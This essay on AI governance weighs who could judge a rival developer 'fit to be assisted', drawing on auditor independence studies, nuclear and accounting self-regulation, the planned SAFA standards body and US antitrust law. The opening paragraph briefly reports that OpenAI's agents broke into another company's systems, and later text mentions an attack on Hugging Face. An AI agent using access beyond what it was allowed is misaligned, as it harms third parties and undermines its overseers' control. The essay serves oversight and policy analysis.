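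An assessor can check for this bias by asking whether they would reach the same judgment if the companies' names were swapped. An assessor at OpenAI who thinks Anthropic's weakened promise disqualifies it should remember that OpenAI has weakened promises too, and that OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's systems. If the assessor judges both companies equally harshly, they must raise their estimate of the risk from OpenAI carrying on alone, which makes helping a rival easier to justify. OpenAI might still refuse to help, but it would have to hold itself to the same standard as Anthropic.

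## Who could make the judgment instead, and would competition law allow it?

An assessor that doubts its own fairness could let someone else decide whether a rival deserves help. This only works if the new judge has less reason to favour a particular answer, which depends largely on who picks, pays and can dismiss that judge. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have limited independence because each developer picked its own evaluators and controls whether they stay.

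### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

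Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was really over. The factories also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations.

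Some auditors worked under both sets of rules, and they were more honest under the new ones. An evaluator's good reputation therefore doesn't remove the need for good rules. But Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. The regulator could also close a factory, which gave the owners a reason to care whether readings were honest.

AI developers could copy most of this design. They would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign evaluators at random, and a second team would repeat part of the work. Even if the second team rechecked only a random fifth of the results, an evaluator who had falsified ten of them would have an 11 per cent chance of escaping notice (0.8 to the power of 10).

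Rechecking works for facts, such as a test score or the number of people with access to model weights. It works much less well for a verdict like "value-aligned", because two honest evaluators could disagree. There are also very few evaluators to choose from. The four in OpenAI's first group each had a different speciality, so a lottery among them would often pick one with the wrong speciality.

### Two industries that reviewed themselves

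After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, inspect and grade every plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, that the utilities cooperated because a serious accident at any one plant would threaten them all.

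Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. The plant's owner acted only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a damning letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

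American accountants began a similar scheme in 1977. Firms that audited listed companies had their work reviewed by another firm every three years, and could choose and pay their reviewer. No major firm ever failed a review. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and passed it, and the result came out about a month after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the scheme, depended on the accountants' professional body for money. In 2000 that body cut off funding for reviews of whether firms were independent of their clients. In 2002 Congress gave the job of inspecting these firms to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

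| Judge | Who picks it | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside an AI developer | The developer | Varies, and some take no fee | The developer |
| Auditors in the Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central fund | The organisers |
| INPO's inspectors | INPO | All the utilities, through dues | INPO, whose board consists of utility executives |
| Accountants' peer reviewers | The firm under review | The firm under review | The firm under review |
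| PCAOB | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Mostly listed companies, through compulsory fees | The SEC |

I think INPO has lasted for more than four decades because of the conditions it worked under rather than better people. No utility could choose a lenient inspector, and a regulator that could close plants backed INPO. The utilities also had little to gain from one another's failures, because most had a local monopoly when they founded INPO. The other large accounting firms, by contrast, took over Andersen's clients when it collapsed.

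AI developers have something in common with both nuclear utilities and accounting firms. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, which is how the utilities came to think about Three Mile Island. But developers also compete for customers, much as accounting firms do, and can gain business when a rival is disgraced. Peer review under the assist clause would be harder still, because a reviewer that gave a good grade might have to stop competing.

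### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In mid-September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with its two main rivals, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) revealed that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A Chinese account of that report by 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its planned functions:

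- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources.

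These functions would help an assessor. Common reporting rules would make it easier to tell a developer with no incidents from one that had not looked for any. An accreditation scheme could maintain the pool of evaluators that a lottery would need. But a developer could meet all of SAFA's standards for testing and disclosure without being fit to receive a rival's model weights.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. The comparison makes SAFA look better than it should. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the SEC approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Nobody has said what SAFA could do to a developer that broke its rules, and no body like the SEC would oversee it.

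The companies had wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

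Membership was also unsettled. The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, but SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Because SAFA would write the standard for which models count, three companies could end up deciding when their competitors come under the rules. Some people in the industry worried that competitors, especially developers of open-weight models, would find it hard to take part in setting the standards.

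The possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list. Barnes and Christiano are well qualified, but METR evaluates two of the founding companies and Christiano helps govern one of them. Experts without such ties will be hard to find in a field this small.

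In late September the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. In its 30 November proposal for shared limits on AI, OpenAI named nobody to check compliance, which suggests that SAFA was not ready for that job.

### Amodei's three steps and OpenAI's thresholds

SAFA belongs to the second step of a plan that Amodei published on 12 September. In the first step, each developer allows embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps do not have to happen strictly in order.

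Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. He argued that models are now capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, which was not true when others called for a pause in 2023. He was not proposing to stop training. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. He also outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

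Under this plan, the evaluators would check each company against common standards while the companies kept competing, and nobody would have to name the developer that deserves to win. A developer that wanted to apply the assist clause could still use the evaluators' findings to see which rivals had met the standards and which had struggled.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November also relies on shared standards. It would require adequate safeguards at each threshold of capability, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin reported that OpenAI suggested perplexity as the common measure of capability and said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

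Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Raising that probability to 1 in 10 reduces the perplexity to 10, so lower is better. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

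A shared perplexity score would help with one condition in the assist clause, since the assessor and the candidate could at least compare how far along they were. But the scores are only comparable if every developer uses the same text, and a developer that had trained on that text would look better than it was, so somebody independent would have to keep the text secret and run the test. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning and better tools, which can improve a model without making it better at predicting text.

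It also doesn't show what safeguards a developer has. Somebody would have to decide whether a developer had enough safeguards to pass the next threshold, which is close to judging whether the developer is "safety-conscious". OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

### The case against letting developers organise this

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei sincerely worries about AI but objected that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf argued that they would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has, at a time when Anthropic was doing well, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

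Karpf's more important objection is to the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors can work beside a bank's employees because the government requires the bank to have them and can punish it, but Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply to join them. One who earns as much will probably be paid with money from people invested in Anthropic. He thought the result would resemble Andersen's relationship with Enron.

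The history of INPO supports Karpf on government power, and the Gujarat experiment supports him on pay. His prediction that evaluators will end up captured is less certain. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold while working inside the company, something Andersen did not do at Enron. But one disagreement in the first few months is weak evidence of how evaluators will behave after several years of wanting to be invited back.

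*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law (the American term for competition law) "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the Trump administration's view that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

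The companies have replies to some of these objections. They asked for federal oversight before planning their own body. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, and added "Whatever we can get through", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points, although he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

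Amodei's position on lawsuits is decent evidence of good faith, because a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would be unlikely to volunteer to remain liable for its own mistakes. But it doesn't address the objection that the companies should not choose their own judge. A government could choose one instead, but it has interests too. For example, an administration that had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing its terms would be a poor judge of whether Anthropic is "value-aligned".

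### When agreeing to stop is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how a court would apply this prohibition to AI developers.

The court would first ask whether there was an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to stop has not made one, even if rivals then follow its example. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were lawful on this basis, assuming it decided on them alone.

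If there was an agreement, the court would decide how closely to examine it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

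Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the association could not defend itself by arguing that competition was harmful. Felstead thought a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Few company lawyers would want to rely on that, because a company that loses pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

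*Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) is an uncomfortable precedent for the assist clause. Two companies had sold competing bar exam courses in Georgia. One agreed to withdraw from the state and license its materials and brand to the other for a share of the revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. A developer that agreed to stop competing and hand over its model weights would be doing something similar, although for a better reason and perhaps without payment.

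Felstead also considered a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself, but high if they sign a joint agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause reliable, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

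#### A lawsuit over a pact made in public

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a complaint dated 18 September 2026, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and other executives' favourable responses as acceptance, and their complaint contains no leaked emails. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

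Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the companies had been working together for several weeks. The complaint cites Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and their decision to proceed without a waiver as evidence of intent.

The companies can respond, with good reason, that executives can agree publicly about a danger without promising one another anything. But in its Charter, OpenAI publicly offers to stop competing under stated conditions. If it acted on that offer after private talks with a candidate, anyone suing would start with better evidence than these four plaintiffs have.

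### How a merger would fare

Of the ways one developer could help another, merging has the most established legal rules. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies above a certain size must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, or many months if officials ask for more information. An agency that objects has to persuade a court to block the deal.

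Officials start by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If five developers had 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the market, the total would be 2,250. A merger of the top two would add 2 × 30 × 25, or 1,500, for a total of 3,750. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume harm if the total exceeds 1,800 and the merger adds more than 100. Even a merger of the two smallest developers, which would add 300, would be over both limits.

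The companies could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that one of them was about to fail. A general appeal to the public good would probably not work. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that possible social or economic benefits did not excuse a merger that lessened competition.

Merging has one legal advantage over a pact. Once officials clear a merger, the two developers are a single company and can stop any of their projects. Until then they must keep competing, because halting a rival project early could break the law. If the candidate may be only two years from AGI, a year-long review would use up half of that time.

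### When a safety standard shuts out a rival

Competition law makes it easier for developers to agree on safety standards than on a pause. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to private standards, because common rules can make products safer and easier to compare. The legal risk grows when competitors use a standard to exclude a rival, as McDonnell & Miller did with the boiler code in the Hydrolevel case.

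Companies can also do this while following the rules. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a fire-safety association was about to vote on approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. They had a real safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court still refused to give the steel companies immunity from antitrust law, because people with a financial interest in the result had decided it.

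SAFA would be more exposed to such a claim if its three founders wrote the thresholds alone. A developer of open-weight models could argue that the founders had designed a test that only closed models could pass. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection, including limits on damages, but only if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The law does not protect the companies that take part in those bodies.

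The same reasoning applies to a list of developers "fit to be assisted". An assessor acting alone can refuse to help a rival for almost any reason. But if several leading developers agreed to withhold help or computing power from anyone missing from the list, a rejected company could call the agreement a boycott. Published criteria, judges without a stake in the result and a right of appeal would make the list easier to defend in court.

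### Is an exemption necessary?

Amodei and Lehane appear to disagree about whether AI developers need the government's help to coordinate legally. Amodei thought some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver and cited airlines as a precedent for rivals cooperating on safety.

Lehane and Amodei are probably talking about different things. Airlines share information about near misses, often with the aviation regulator involved, but they do not agree to fly fewer planes. If AI developers only exchange safety findings, Lehane is probably right. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Amodei has the better case if developers want to agree on the pace of development.

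Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Several suggested that developers ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favorable letter would reassure a developer about federal enforcement but would not stop consumers or states from suing.

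Congress could offer firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawmakers added it to the annual defence bill, although in September its chances of passing that year looked slim. The exemption would cover warnings about a dangerous model but not a promise to stop building one. Felstead thought the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers who stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring.

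The table shows what a developer could do under American law. Regulators elsewhere, particularly in the European Union, could raise their own objections.

| Action | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Slow or stop its own work | Lawful if it decides alone |
| Publish its criteria, safety research or evaluators' findings | Lawful if it decides alone |
| Campaign with rivals for a law that slows everyone | Lawful, even jointly |
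| Exchange safety findings or test a rival's models | Usually lawful if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Give a rival weights or staff without promising to stop competing | Depends on the terms, and may need merger clearance |
| Agree with a rival to stop competing | High risk without a new law |
| Agree with rivals on a limit to capability | High risk without a new law |
| Merge with a rival | Must notify officials and wait |

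OpenAI could therefore keep the first half of its promise at any time, by deciding alone to stop competing. The second half, helping a rival, involves another company, and the legal risk grows if OpenAI asks for anything in return. But a sensible assessor would ask for something, such as continued access for evaluators or a say in when the candidate pauses. OpenAI could reduce the risk by requesting a business review letter from the Justice Department before any rival is close to AGI, while there is still time to change the terms.
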